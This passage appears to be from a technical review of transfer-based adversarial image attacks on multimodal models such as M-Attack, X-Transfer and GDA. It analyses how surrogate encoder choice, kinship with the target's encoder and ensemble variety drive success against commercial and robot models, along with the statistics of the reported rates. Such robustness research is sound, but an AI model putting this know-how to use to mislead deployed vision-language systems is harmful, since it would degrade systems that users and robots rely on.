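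The same paper reports a larger rise when the attack was a visible patch on the picture, from 56% success with the pool of 32 to 96% with the pool of 64. Pool size probably isn't the cause of this rise, because Huang and colleagues also relaxed the penalty on the patch's size as the pool grew, which let the last patch cover more of the picture.

Huang and colleagues looked at which encoders X-Transfer chose most often from the largest pool. The top ten were mostly vision transformers and were trained on several different datasets, which they take as a sign that varied training data is important. However, the selection rule favours encoders that are hard to fool, and these don't necessarily help in attacking an unseen target. Removing the ten encoders, or replacing them with encoders trained on a single dataset, would test whether varied training data matters.

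Patterns made using ResNets, which are convolutional, worked poorly on vision transformers, while patterns made using vision transformers also worked on convolutional encoders. Replacing half of a set of vision transformers with ResNets would therefore add variety but might well weaken the attack.

These experiments did not target any commercial models. Huang and colleagues did test open multimodal models, and on BLIP-2 the loss in caption quality grew from 45% to 53% and then 64% as they expanded the pool of surrogate encoders. BLIP-2 uses an encoder from the EVA-CLIP family, and the largest pool added two big encoders from that family, so the last increase may be due more to their similarity to the target's encoder than to the number of surrogates.

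### From one encoder to four in M-Attack

When Li and colleagues reduced M-Attack's ensemble to one encoder, its keyword matching rates and success rate both fell by about 40%. They also say that cropping and the ensemble together improved the attack by more than the sum of their separate effects. An ensemble appears to help only when the method already transfers. SGHA-Attack averaged over three CLIP encoders and still succeeded at most 4% of the time on commercial models.

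Li and colleagues give two reasons why an ensemble should help, both concerning differences between the encoders. Using several encoders should pick out the content that most vision models recognise, and using different patch sizes should capture both fine detail and overall structure.

Their results from removing one encoder at a time support this emphasis. Removing g/14 from the three-encoder ensemble reduced attack success on GPT-4o far more than removing either of the other two. If only the number of encoders mattered, the three reductions would have been about the same.

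M-Attack-V2 provides a test in which the number stays fixed. Zhao and colleagues tried six sets of four surrogates. Every set contained OpenAI's B/32 and LAION's B/32, and only the other two encoders changed:

| Encoders added to the two B/32 encoders | GPT-4o | Claude 3.7 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI B/16, LAION B/16 | 99% | 68% | 90% |
| LAION B/16, bigG/14 | 99% | 73% | 93% |
| OpenAI B/16, bigG/14 (final choice) | 99% | 67% | 97% |
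| DINOv2 B, bigG/14 | 97% | 65% | 93% |
| OpenAI B/16, DINOv2 B | 98% | 63% | 96% |
| OpenAI B/16, DINOv2 S | 97% | 59% | 90% |

Success rates differ little between the encoder sets. The widest range is 14 points, on Claude 3.7, and six independent tests of 100 pairs with the same true success rate would typically span about 12 points. On GPT-4o and Gemini, most of the sets had success rates too close to 100% for a better set to score noticeably higher.

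Replacing LAION's B/16 with OpenAI's, with bigG/14 in both sets, comes closest to testing variety in training data alone. The number of encoders, their sizes and their patch sizes stay the same, but the set changes from three LAION encoders and one from OpenAI to two of each. The ASR stayed at 99% on GPT-4o, fell from 73% to 67% on Claude 3.7 and rose from 93% to 97% on Gemini 2.5 Pro.

The share of pictures with every keyword matched rose from 23% to 40% on GPT-4o, from 9% to 11% on Claude and from 19% to 22% on Gemini. Only the increase on GPT-4o is too large to explain easily by chance, and even that may be inflated, because Zhao and colleagues chose the final set for its results in these trials.

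Replacing either of the B/16 encoders used alongside bigG/14 with DINOv2 B, which was trained without captions, lowered the ASR slightly or left it unchanged on each of the three targets. This suggests that adding an encoder with very different training does not always help, although losing a B/16 encoder may have cancelled out a gain.

On each target, the sets of four encoders did only about as well as that target's best same-patch pair. No pair did well on all three targets, so the main benefit of using four encoders with mixed patch sizes was a single image that worked on all three.

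### Adding encoders that are not CLIP models

The newest targets leave more room for improvement. For their 2026 tests, Zhao and colleagues added DINOv2 B and the multimodal InternVL3-1B to the final set of four CLIP encoders and kept every other setting the same. They also ran M-Attack-V2 with the surrogates of a rival method, MPCAttack, which include the same two models but not LAION's B/32.

| Attack and surrogates | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.1 Sol | GPT-6 Luna | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Grok 4.7 | Gemini 3.8 Flash |
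|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| M-Attack-V2, four CLIP encoders | 60% | 61% | 76% | 97% | 98% | 95% |
| M-Attack-V2, the same four plus both models | 73% | 75% | 83% | 99% | 99% | 99% |
| M-Attack-V2, MPCAttack's five surrogates | 74% | 62% | 81% | 98% | 100% | 99% |
| MPCAttack, its own five surrogates | 48% | 38% | 49% | 98% | 100% | 100% |

Adding both models raised the attack success rate by 13 points on GPT-6 Astra and 14 on GPT-6.1 Sol. This is the best evidence that a more varied ensemble helps against current commercial models. The share of pictures with every keyword matched, a stricter measure, also rose, from 20% to 29% on Astra, from 16% to 28% on Sol and from 18% to 24% on Luna. The attack success rate on the other three models was already close to 100%.

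Each of the two main gains is about twice its standard error if the runs were independent. Results for the four-encoder attack vary between runs. For other runs at the same budget, Zhao and colleagues report 68% and 69% on Astra, 64% and 69% on Sol, and 58% and 72% on Luna. Both sets that include the added models beat all three four-encoder results on Astra and Luna, but only the set of six does so on Sol. The improvement is therefore probably real, but it may be smaller than 13 or 14 points. Zhao and colleagues did not repeat this comparison on their larger collection of 1,000 pairs.

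Total size is an unlikely explanation, because InternVL3-1B and DINOv2 B together are smaller than bigG/14, which was already in the ensemble. InternVL3-1B has roughly a billion parameters, judging by its name and counting its language model, and DINOv2 B has about 86 million.

Some of the gain could come simply from using six surrogates instead of four, and no test added two more CLIP encoders to check this. MPCAttack's set partly tests it, since it is the set of six without LAION's B/32. Success with that set was almost the same on Astra and Luna, which fits the idea that variety produces the gain, because the set still includes the similar B/32 from OpenAI. On Sol, however, success was 13 points lower, which removed almost all of the gain. Either LAION's B/32 matters particularly on Sol or one of these runs was unusually high or low.

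The earlier variance example shows why two unusual encoders could do more than two familiar ones. Start with four encoders whose remainders have a correlation of 0.8, which gives a variance of 0.85. Two more of the same kind lower it only to 0.83. If the two newcomers instead have a correlation of 0.3 with the others and with each other, the average correlation over all 15 pairs falls to 0.5, and the variance becomes

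$$\frac{1}{6}+\frac{5}{6}\times 0.5\approx 0.58.$$

Zhao and colleagues' transfer matrix is some evidence that DINOv2 B differs from the CLIP encoders in this way. The matrix covers three of the final ensemble's four CLIP encoders. Pictures altered using one of these three scored 0.47 on average on the other two, but only 0.16 on DINOv2 B. An attack on the CLIP encoders alone therefore has little effect on DINOv2 B, and adding DINOv2 B to the ensemble forces the perturbation to include something it otherwise would not. The matrix doesn't show whether that addition affects a GPT-6 model.

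InternVL3-1B's image encoder feeds its output to a language model, as the encoder in a commercial model does, so it may help because it resembles the targets rather than because it differs from CLIP. If it also has a higher input resolution, that could explain part of the gain. DINOv2 B commonly takes 224-pixel images with 14-pixel patches, like bigG/14, so an improvement from adding it alone would suggest that its training helped rather than its resolution. Zhao and colleagues always added the two models together, so it is impossible to tell how much each contributed.

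MPCAttack's results show that the attack method matters even when the surrogates are the same. With identical sets of five, M-Attack-V2 succeeded more often than MPCAttack by 26 percentage points on Astra, 24 on Sol and 32 on Luna. Even M-Attack-V2 with four CLIP encoders beat MPCAttack on all three, by 12 to 27 points. On Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, where both methods nearly always succeeded, MPCAttack matched every keyword slightly more often than M-Attack-V2 with the set of six (51% against 45% on Claude and 55% against 49% on Gemini).

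## Resemblance between the surrogate and the target's own encoder

InternVL3-1B may have helped against the GPT-6 models because its encoder resembles theirs, and the same could be true of any surrogate that transfers unusually well. If a company built its encoder from a public one, or trained it on similar captioned images, attacks made with the public encoder would transfer well whatever its size. An experiment meant to compare encoder sizes could then be measuring how closely each surrogate resembles the target's encoder.

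The surrogate most closely resembles the target's encoder when both have exactly the same weights. The resemblance is weaker when they only belong to the same family, either because the target's encoder was fine-tuned from the surrogate or because the same developer trained both on the same data. Unrelated encoders share only what any network learns from everyday photographs.

We can extend the earlier split of the surrogate's gradient into shared and private parts to cover families of encoders. Let $u$ be the part that most encoders share, $w$ the part that only relatives share and $z$ the part that belongs to one encoder. If the three parts are at right angles to each other and equally long, the cosine between the surrogate's gradient and the target's is 1 for an identical encoder, 2/3 for a relative and 1/3 for an unrelated encoder. The equal lengths are invented, but the example shows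 how attacks made on a surrogate can transfer well to its relatives and poorly to unrelated encoders.

### Relatives and strangers among open models

Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) attacked four open models that match pictures with captions in *Improving Adversarial Transferability on Vision-Language Pre-training Models via Surrogate-Specific Bias Correction*. Two are OpenAI CLIP models, one with a vision transformer and one with a convolutional encoder. The other two, ALBEF and TCL, combine picture and text more closely. The attack changed the picture within a budget of 8 and replaced one word of the caption. The table shows how often a correct caption lost first place in the search results.

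| Surrogate | CLIP transformer | CLIP convolutional | ALBEF | TCL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP transformer | 100% | 83% | 62% | 65% |
| CLIP convolutional | 71% | 100% | 50% | 59% |
| ALBEF | 70% | 71% | 100% | 98% |
| TCL | 68% | 69% | 93% | 100% |

Attacks built on each surrogate worked best against that same encoder and next best against the one most closely related to it. The convolutional CLIP model has no patches, so a shared patch grid cannot explain why attacks built on either CLIP model also worked against the other. Their shared training is the more likely reason.

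The method also gives some evidence that a family-specific part of the gradient exists. It computes a second perturbation on a nearly blank picture, where there is little content to exploit, and subtracts from the main gradient most of whatever points the same way as the second perturbation's gradient. With ALBEF as the surrogate, this correction raised success from 57% to 70% on the CLIP transformer and from 59% to 71% on the convolutional model. On TCL, ALBEF's relative, success slipped from 93% to 92%. Removing $w$ should have this effect, since only relatives benefit from it. (The 92% and the table's 98% appear to come from the same setting, a discrepancy that Yu and colleagues do not explain.)

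### Matched and mismatched surrogates against LLaVA

Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct test on a full multimodal model in *Grounding-Driven Attack*. Their target was LLaVA-1.5, whose encoder is CLIP L/14. Their attack, GDA, is untargeted and concentrates the perturbation on the parts of the picture that a caption mentions, with an average budget of 8 per pixel. A vision-language model then judged whether LLaVA's description could still fit the original picture. The table includes three earlier attacks that the team ran with the same surrogates.

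| Surrogate | GDA | VT-Attack | Attack-Bard | Cui and colleagues' attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP L/14 | 55.4% | 46.0% | 38.4% | 41.8% |
| CLIP B/16 | 36.6% | 28.4% | 21.0% | 28.4% |
| SigLIP | 34.2% | 28.4% | 24.6% | 19.8% |
| DINOv2 B | 19.6% | 19.2% | 16.4% | 16.0% |

The matched surrogate won by at least 13 points with every attack. The order of B/16 and SigLIP is less certain, because B/16 was ahead with GDA by an amount that chance could explain and behind with Attack-Bard. The published B/16 figures for VT-Attack and for Cui et al.'s attack are identical on every measure, which suggests a copying error.

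L/14 is also three and a half times the size of B/16, so comparing them cannot separate the effect of resemblance from that of size. DINOv2 B is more informative because it is about as large as B/16. It has the same 14-pixel patches as LLaVA's encoder, yet it did worst. Its 20% may even be close to the rate for unaltered pictures, which Zhang and colleagues do not report for this task. DINOv2's lack of a text encoder could handicap it, since GDA needs text to locate the important regions. But DINOv2 B also came last with Attack-Bard, which uses only image features.

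Using L/14 as the surrogate for every target keeps surrogate size constant across the comparison. The last two columns come from a separate test in which the models sorted small images into ten classes.

| Target | Its encoder | Wrong descriptions | Wrong classes, unaltered | Wrong classes, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenFlamingo | CLIP L/14 | 99.8% | 54.0% | 99.6% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | CLIP L/14 | 55.4% | 7.2% | 65.2% |
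| InternVL3 | InternViT | 41.2% | 17.2% | 67.4% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | Its own vision transformer | 39.0% | 9.6% | 51.0% |
| BLIP-2 | EVA-CLIP | 38.6% | 28.4% | 84.0% |
| Kimi-VL | MoonViT | 33.2% | 13.4% | 54.6% |

The two models with L/14 encoders gave wrong descriptions most often. This difference nearly disappears in classification, where errors rose by 58 points on LLaVA, 56 on BLIP-2 and 50 on InternVL3.

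The 44-point gap between OpenFlamingo and LLaVA is as striking as any effect of matching the surrogate to the target's encoder. OpenFlamingo is the weaker model and misclassified more than half of the unaltered images. LLaVA-1.5 takes 336-pixel images, so if the surrogate was the standard 224-pixel L/14, LLaVA's encoder was very similar to the surrogate but not identical.

An older attack that used the whole of BLIP-2 as its surrogate succeeded 84% of the time on BLIP-2, but only 28% on LLaVA and 23% to 27% on Qwen2.5-VL, InternVL3 and Kimi-VL. GDA with L/14 did better on all four of these other models, although BLIP-2's encoder has about three times as many parameters as L/14. The attacks also differ in method, so the results don't isolate the effect of the surrogate.

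Zhang and colleagues also attacked commercial models, using L/14, B/16 and B/32 together with random changes to the input. GDA succeeded 80% of the time on GPT-4o, 67% on Gemini 2.0 Flash and 82% on GPT-5.4. They did not vary the surrogates in these attacks, so the results cannot show whether any of the three encoders is related to a target's own.

A stronger attack can partly make up for a surrogate's lack of resemblance to the target's encoder. Nie and colleagues tested the original M-Attack, with its three CLIP surrogates, on 24 targets. It succeeded 74% of the time on LLaVA-1.6, the highest rate for any target, and 27% on Google's open Gemma 3. Their own O-Attack, with the same surrogates, reached 96% and 71%. The gap between the two models narrowed from 47 points to 25, partly because LLaVA-1.6's rate could rise by at most 26 points.

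O-Attack's use of layers before the last rests on a measurement of resemblance. Nie and colleagues fed 1,000 pictures to a surrogate and a target and compared the two sets of vectors using centred kernel alignment (CKA). If $X$ and $Y$ hold the vectors from the two encoders, with one row per picture and the average subtracted, then

$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\|Y^{\top}X\|_F^2}{\|X^{\top}X\|_F\,\|Y^{\top}Y\|_F},$$

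where $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. The score is high when both encoders place the same pictures close together, even if their vectors differ in length. For g/14 and InternVL-3.5, some pairs of layers before the last resembled each other more than the final pair did. Two encoders can therefore have more in common than their final embeddings suggest. As with other comparisons on ordinary pictures, though, their gradients may still disagree.

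### A robot model and its ancestor

*Black-Box Adversarial Patch Attacks on VLAs via Ancestor VLM Exploitation* (Pang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) studies attacks in which the surrogate is the target's ancestor. The targets are models that choose a robot's next action from a camera picture and an instruction. Developers usually make such a model by fine-tuning a public multimodal model, which serves here as the surrogate. The attack places a visible printed square over 5% of the camera's view. This report calls the square a sticker to avoid confusion with encoder patches.

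The main target, OpenVLA, is built on Prismatic-7B and uses the same two encoders, DINOv2 and SigLIP. The table shows the share of simulated tasks that the robot still completed, so lower figures mean a stronger attack.

| Sticker | What the surrogate shares with OpenVLA | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | — | 68.8% |
| Random noise | — | 49.0% |
| Computed on Prismatic-7B | Direct ancestor | 33.2% |
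| Computed on LLaVA-1.5-7B | Language model, but not the encoders | 43.8% |
| Computed on PaliGemma-3B | A SigLIP-based encoder, but not the language model | 48.7% |

Prismatic and LLaVA both have 7 billion parameters, so total size cannot explain why Prismatic, the target's ancestor, leads LLaVA by more than ten points. PaliGemma is both smaller and more distantly related to the target, and either difference could explain its failure. Prismatic also has two encoders, while the other two models have one each.

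Pang and colleagues conclude that transfer weakens with architectural distance and that sharing a language model is not enough. LLaVA's middle ranking is harder to explain than this suggests. One version of their attack disrupts only the vectors that enter the language model, so it computes the sticker without using the language model's weights. With that version, stickers computed on LLaVA still left fewer tasks completed (44.6%) than stickers computed on PaliGemma (49.0%). PaliGemma's encoder belongs to the SigLIP family, as does one of OpenVLA's, while LLaVA's does not, so sharing that family evidently helped little.

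The attack method mattered about as much as the choice of surrogate. EDPA, an earlier method, was weaker when computed on the correct ancestor than the new attack was when computed on LLaVA. The target still completed 46.2% of tasks under that EDPA attack.

Attacks computed on a target's ancestor do not always transfer to the target either. The robot model π0.5 descends from PaliGemma, but it still completed 92% to 94% of its tasks with stickers computed on PaliGemma, compared with 95% with random noise. With an older attack computed on OpenVLA, which is not its ancestor, it completed 88%, or 83% when the attack used different training pictures. Pang and colleagues suggest that π0.5's extensive further training moved its internal representations away from PaliGemma's, and that refining each action in many small steps smooths out disturbances. They did not test the two explanations separately.

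Further training can also deliberately remove an inherited weakness. In *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026), pictures altered using CLIP reduced a CLIP-based model's caption score to between 2 and 3. With FARE, a version of CLIP fine-tuned to resist such attacks, the score stayed between 114 and 117. A company could therefore fine-tune a public encoder so that attacks made using the original barely affect it.

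### If a commercial encoder descended from a public one

Suppose that one of the commercial targets had an encoder fine-tuned from a public model. Several results that researchers credit to size, patch size or resolution would then be unsurprising:

| Result | Property credited | Ancestor that would also explain it |
|---|---|---|
| The B/32 pair beat the B/16 pair on Claude 3.7, 70% to 16% | Patch size | A public encoder with 32-pixel patches |
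| Removing g/14 cut M-Attack's success on GPT-4o from 95% to 66% | Patch size, or number of parameters | A CLIP encoder trained on LAION data |
| L/14 at 336 pixels beat L/14 at 224 on GPT-4V, 31% to 20% | Input resolution | OpenAI's own 336-pixel L/14 |

Kinship between the surrogate and the target's encoder should produce results that the other explanations would not. If Claude 3.7's encoder descended from OpenAI's B/32, then OpenAI's B/32 should be a much better surrogate than LAION's B/32, whereas a benefit from patch size should appear with both. Nobody has published that comparison.

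Existing results limit how much resemblance can explain about transfer. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 and Claude 3.5 are unlikely to contain an exact copy of B/16, B/32 or g/14, because AttackVLM succeeded at most 2% of the time with each of these encoders as the surrogate, and an attack computed on the target's own encoder should do far better. On GPT-4o, M-Attack-V2 succeeded more than 90% of the time with each of the pairs of B/16, 14-pixel CLIP and DINOv2 encoders. These encoders differ in developer, data and training method, so GPT-4o's encoder can hardly resemble them all closely, and general visual features must account for most of the transfer. Resemblance could explain much more of the transfer to Claude 3.7, where only one of the four pairs worked well.

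### What developers disclose

Developers of open models usually name their encoders, so Zhang and colleagues could sort their open targets by resemblance to L/14. Developers of the main closed targets disclose much less. OpenAI withheld GPT-4's architecture from its technical report, and Anthropic has not published the design of Claude's encoder.

Gemini could plausibly use an encoder related to SigLIP, since Google uses SigLIP in its open models. Google's technical report on Gemma 3 describes a SigLIP encoder with about 400 million parameters that takes 896-pixel images, and PaliGemma also has a SigLIP-based encoder. However, a company can give its flagship model a different encoder from its open ones. Attack results do not settle whether the encoders are related. In Nie and colleagues' tests, M-Attack succeeded 38% of the time on Gemini 3.1 and 27% on Gemma 3, but success rates on OpenFlamingo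 and LLaVA differ by more than that even though their encoders are nearly the same.

Kimi-VL would allow a better test of the effect of shared ancestry than any closed model. According to its developer, Moonshot AI, the model's encoder, MoonViT, was initialized from SigLIP So400m and then trained further. Zhang and colleagues used L/14 as the surrogate against Kimi-VL and used SigLIP only against LLaVA. Testing both surrogates on both targets would separate the effect of shared ancestry from that of size. If L/14 worked better on LLaVA and So400m worked better on Kimi-VL, surrogate size could not explain the reversal.

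## Differences between commercial targets and the precision of the figures

M-Attack uses the same three encoders against every target, while companies keep releasing new versions of those targets. If the gap between small surrogates and large commercial models were widening, the attack should do worse on each new version.

### Success by target and generation

The table gives attack success rates on 100 pairs of images at a budget of 16. It includes FOA-Attack, introduced in *Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs via Feature Optimal Alignment* (Jia, Gao and colleagues, 2025). FOA-Attack matches the images' embeddings, as M-Attack does, but also groups similar patches in each image and matches the groups.

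| Developer | Target | M-Attack | FOA-Attack | M-Attack-V2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4o | 95% | — | 99% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5 | 98% | 94% | 100% |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | 40% | 44% | 60% |
| OpenAI | GPT-6.1 Sol | 40% | 45% | 61% |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Luna | 24% | 22% | 76% |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.5 | 29% | — | — |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.7 | 37% | — | 67% |
| Anthropic | Claude 4.0 | 8% | — | 30% |
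| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 85% | 87% | 97% |
| Google | Gemini 2.0 | 78% | — | — |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83% | — | 97% |
| Google | Gemini 3.8 Flash | 88% | 92% | 95% |
| xAI | Grok 4.7 | 95% | 97% | 98% |

OpenAI's models became much harder to mislead after GPT-5. Anthropic's became easier to mislead, with a dip at Claude 4.0, and Google's hardly changed. A size gap that widened with every generation would not produce these three patterns.

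Some of the variation could come from how researchers ran the tests. Zhao and colleagues tested the older models in their paper at a sampling temperature of 0, which makes answers nearly repeatable, and used GPT-4o as the judge. They tested the current models with the providers' default sampling and used GPT-6.1 Sol as the judge, so Sol also rated its own descriptions.

The results of AttackVLM, which almost never succeeds, suggest that the change of judge raised scores. At the lowest keyword level, AttackVLM scored 7% to 9% on GPT-4o in the tests by Li and colleagues, and 13% or 14% on GPT-6 Astra in the newer tests. The newer judge may accept looser matches, or the newer models may write longer descriptions. M-Attack's score at that level still fell from 89% on GPT-5 to 51% on Astra. A stricter judge is unlikely to explain this drop, because AttackVLM's scores rose and M-Attack succeeded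 85% to 95% of the time on Claude Sonnet 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.7 under the same new judge.

Reasoning settings also differ between rows. The Claude 4.0 figures are for its "thinking" mode, according to Zhao and colleagues' project page, while M-Attack's 37% is for Claude 3.7 without extended reasoning. Reasoning made little difference in the tests that varied it. M-Attack scored 35% on Claude 3.7 with extended reasoning, and 98%, 96% and 93% on GPT-5 at low, medium and high effort. M-Attack-V2 scored 100%, 96% and 99% at the same GPT-5 levels.

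*Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment* (2026) compares some older and newer models in a single table. It gives the following results for M-Attack-V2:

| Target | Average similarity rating | Success at a threshold of 0.8 | Success at a threshold of 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.65 | 39.5% | 10.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.35 | 5.5% | 0.6% |
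| Gemini 2.5 | 0.51 | 14.7% | 3.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 | 0.40 | 11.1% | 1.9% |
| Claude 4.6 | 0.52 | 21.5% | 4.9% |
| Claude 4.7 | 0.55 | 23.5% | 5.7% |

The average rating, which doesn't depend on a threshold, falls by almost half from GPT-4o to GPT-5.4, falls less between the two Gemini models and rises slightly between the two Claude models. OpenAI's models had therefore become harder to mislead before GPT-6. The drop between the Gemini models doesn't appear in the first table, which includes a different set of Gemini models and uses a lenient threshold.

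The attack called "M-Attack-V2" also varies between papers, so its reported success rates can differ even when the target and threshold are the same. The surrogates listed for this test include g/14, whereas Zhao and colleagues used the larger bigG/14. Yuan and colleagues ran M-Attack-V2 without its extra target images to keep the comparison with other methods fair.

### Target size

Even a steady decline across generations would not establish that the target model's size matters, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not publish the parameter counts of these models. A newer model is not necessarily larger, and the Gemini rows mix Flash and Pro models.

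Liu and colleagues included three open targets in their test with 12 CLIP encoders, which allows a limited check. The figures below are averages over the five intended objects, and an attack counted as a success if the target mentioned the object.

| Target | Parameters | Success at a budget of 8 | Success at a budget of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-VL 7B | 7 billion | 44% | 84% |
| Llama-3.2 90B | 90 billion | 38% | 79% |
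| Pixtral Large | about 124 billion | 39% | 78% |
| GPT-4o | Undisclosed | 47% | 86% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Undisclosed | 38% | 73% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Undisclosed | 32% | 78% |

The two large open models have at least 12 times as many parameters as DeepSeek-VL, but the attack's success rate was only five or six percentage points lower on them. The gap varied by object. At a budget of 16, the attack succeeded 87% of the time for "ship" on all three models, while for "deer" it succeeded 91% of the time on DeepSeek-VL and 77% on Pixtral Large.

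Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a lower average than either Llama or Pixtral at the larger budget, and Gemini 1.5 Pro had the lowest average of any model at the smaller one. But Liu and colleagues take the results for Llama and Pixtral as a sign that developers are building more robust models.

In an earlier test, they attacked three smaller open models using ordinary image classifiers as surrogates. The most resistant was Phi-3-vision, which has about 4 billion parameters, compared with about 7 billion for each of the other two. They note that this conflicts with the traditional view that more parameters make a model more robust.

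These parameter counts cover the whole model, but the attack acts on the image encoder. In the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaVA-1.5, the encoder accounts for about 4% of the total. Most of the extra parameters in a 90-billion-parameter model may be in its language model. The three open models also come from different developers, so they differ in training and design as well as size. A better test would use one family of open models and enlarge the encoder and the language model separately.

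### Sampling error on 100 pairs

If an attack succeeds on a share $p$ of $n$ independent pairs of images, the 95% interval is approximately

$$p\pm1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

For M-Attack-V2's 60% on GPT-6 Astra, the formula gives an interval of 50% to 70%. Near 100%, the formula is too simple because the interval becomes lopsided. A better method gives about 89% to 98% for M-Attack's 95% on GPT-4o.

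The difference between two independent rates is less certain than either rate alone. If both rates are near 60%, the difference has a margin of error of about 14 points either way. By this standard, M-Attack's drop from 98% on GPT-5 to 40% on Astra is far too large to be chance, but its rise from 78% to 88% across the Gemini models could be due to chance.

Researchers can do better when they test two sets of surrogates on the same pairs of images. Some pairs are easy for almost any attack and others are hard, and this variation affects both rates in the same way. Suppose that only the first attack succeeds on $b$ pairs and only the second on $c$. The difference between their rates is $(c-b)/n$, and its standard error is approximately

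$$\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{b+c-\frac{(c-b)^2}{n}}.$$

Pairs on which both attacks succeed or both fail do not appear in the formula. Take the rise from 60% to 73% on Astra when Zhao and colleagues added two models that are not CLIP encoders to the surrogates. The standard error depends on how often the two sets of surrogates disagreed:

| Pairs won only by the smaller set | Pairs won only by the larger set | Standard error | Difference in standard errors |
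|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 29 | 6.6 points | 2.0 |
| 7 | 20 | 5.0 points | 2.6 |
| 0 | 13 | 3.4 points | 3.9 |

The first row is roughly what we would expect if success with one set were unrelated to success with the other. In the last row, the larger set succeeds wherever the smaller one does, which makes the same 13-point gain strong evidence. The M-Attack papers report only total success rates, so readers cannot tell which row is closest to the truth. Publishing the result for each image pair would make many existing surrogate tests more informative without new experiments.

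### Lower rates on 1,000 pairs

Zhao and colleagues repeated their main comparison on 1,000 pairs, including the original 100, for five of the six current commercial models. Each cell gives the rate on 100 pairs, then the rate on 1,000.

| Target | M-Attack | FOA-Attack | M-Attack-V2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 40% / 28% | 44% / 36% | 60% / 53% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 40% / 26% | 45% / 33% | 61% / 52% |
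| GPT-6 Luna | 24% / 32% | 22% / 24% | 76% / 61% |
| Grok 4.7 | 95% / 87% | 97% / 91% | 98% / 97% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 88% / 72% | 92% / 78% | 95% / 88% |

Thirteen of the 15 rates fell. M-Attack's success rate had also fallen on older targets when Li and colleagues moved to 1,000 images, from 95% to 87% on GPT-4o, from 78% to 76% on Gemini 2.0 and from 29% to 19% on Claude 3.5.

The most likely reason is that the usual 100 pairs are easier than average. Every attack runs on the same 100, so an easy sample raises all the rates. New runs may also have contributed, because Zhao and colleagues regenerated the altered pictures for M-Attack and M-Attack-V2. However, FOA-Attack's rates also fell, even though they used the pictures its developers had released. With 1,000 pairs, the margin of error for a rate near 53% shrinks to about three percentage points either way.

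M-Attack-V2 still comes first on all five targets. Its lead over M-Attack grew on four of them, for example from 20 to 25 points on Astra and from 7 to 16 on Gemini, but shrank from 52 to 29 on Luna. FOA-Attack beats M-Attack by 4 to 8 points on the other four targets but trails it by 8 on Luna, a gap of about four standard errors.

### The success threshold

The choice of threshold can change a success rate more than any of these sampling errors. Li and colleagues recalculated M-Attack's results on 1,000 images at several thresholds:

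| Threshold | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.0 | Claude 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 86.8% | 76.3% | 19.4% |
| 0.4 | 61.4% | 44.4% | 5.5% |
| 0.5 | 61.4% | 44.4% | 5.5% |
| 0.6 | 39.9% | 28.4% | 3.1% |
| 0.7 | 39.9% | 28.4% | 3.1% |
| 0.8 | 23.4% | 15.0% | 1.7% |
| 0.9 | 5.6% | 2.2% | 0.5% |

Raising the threshold from 0.3 to 0.6 cuts the success rate on GPT-4o by more than half for the same pictures and descriptions. The rates do not change between 0.4 and 0.5 or between 0.6 and 0.7, so the judge must have used only a few distinct ratings. About a quarter of the GPT-4o descriptions got the lowest rating that counts as a success, which indicates only a shared general theme.

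If a new judge scored that one group of descriptions a step lower, the success rate on GPT-4o would fall by about 25 points. Running both judges on the same descriptions would measure the effect of replacing GPT-4o with GPT-6.1 Sol as the judge, but Zhao and colleagues do not report such a test.

The choice of threshold can also change the ranking of attacks. On Claude 3.5, an older method, AnyAttack, scored 21.1% at a threshold of 0.3 and M-Attack scored 19.4%. At 0.6, AnyAttack scored 1.5% and M-Attack 3.1%.

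### Repeated runs on GPT-6 Luna

Zhao and colleagues report different success rates for M-Attack-V2 on GPT-6 Luna across their tests. The rate is 76% in the main comparison and in the test of different surrogate sets, but 58% in the tests that vary the budget and remove components. It is 72% at the standard setting in the test that varies the step size, which controls how far each update changes the picture.

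As far as the paper states, these runs all use a budget of 16, the same number of steps, the same four encoders and 100 image pairs. The average size of the pixel changes is also almost identical in the main comparison and the budget test, so a different budget cannot explain the gap.

Random variation in the model's wording is unlikely to explain the whole gap between 76% and 58%. This variation would be greatest if every picture had the same probability of success, about 67%, and even then two runs would differ by 18 points or more less than 1% of the time. The share of pictures that matched at least a quarter of the keywords differs even more, at 78% and 53%. The gap between 76% and 58% is the largest of several on the GPT-6 models, which makes chance somewhat more plausible, but random wording still seems insufficient to explain it.

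Zhao and colleagues do not explain the difference, but they warn that providers update their models, and OpenAI may have changed Luna between the runs. The runs may also have used different sets of altered pictures. When another test varied M-Attack-V2's own settings, success on Luna ranged from 58% to 80% without a consistent trend.

The apparent gain from adding the two models depends on which run is the baseline. The 83% on Luna with both models added is 7 points above the 76% run, 11 above the 72% run and 25 above the 58% run.

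M-Attack's rate on Luna is also unstable. At the standard step size it scored 24% in one table and 21% in another, but 39% at the slightly larger step that M-Attack-V2 uses. M-Attack therefore trailed in the main comparison partly because of its smaller step size. When both attacks use the larger step, M-Attack-V2 still leads by 33 points on Luna, 32 on Astra and 35 on Sol.

### Which surrogate differences survive

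The table below applies the formula for independent samples to several surrogate comparisons. All used 100 pairs, and no published study has repeated any of them on 1,000.

| Change of surrogates | Target | Success | Difference in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two B/16 encoders to two B/32 encoders | Claude 3.7 | 16% to 70% | 9.2 |
| M-Attack without g/14 | Gemini 2.0 | 78% to 39% | 6.1 |
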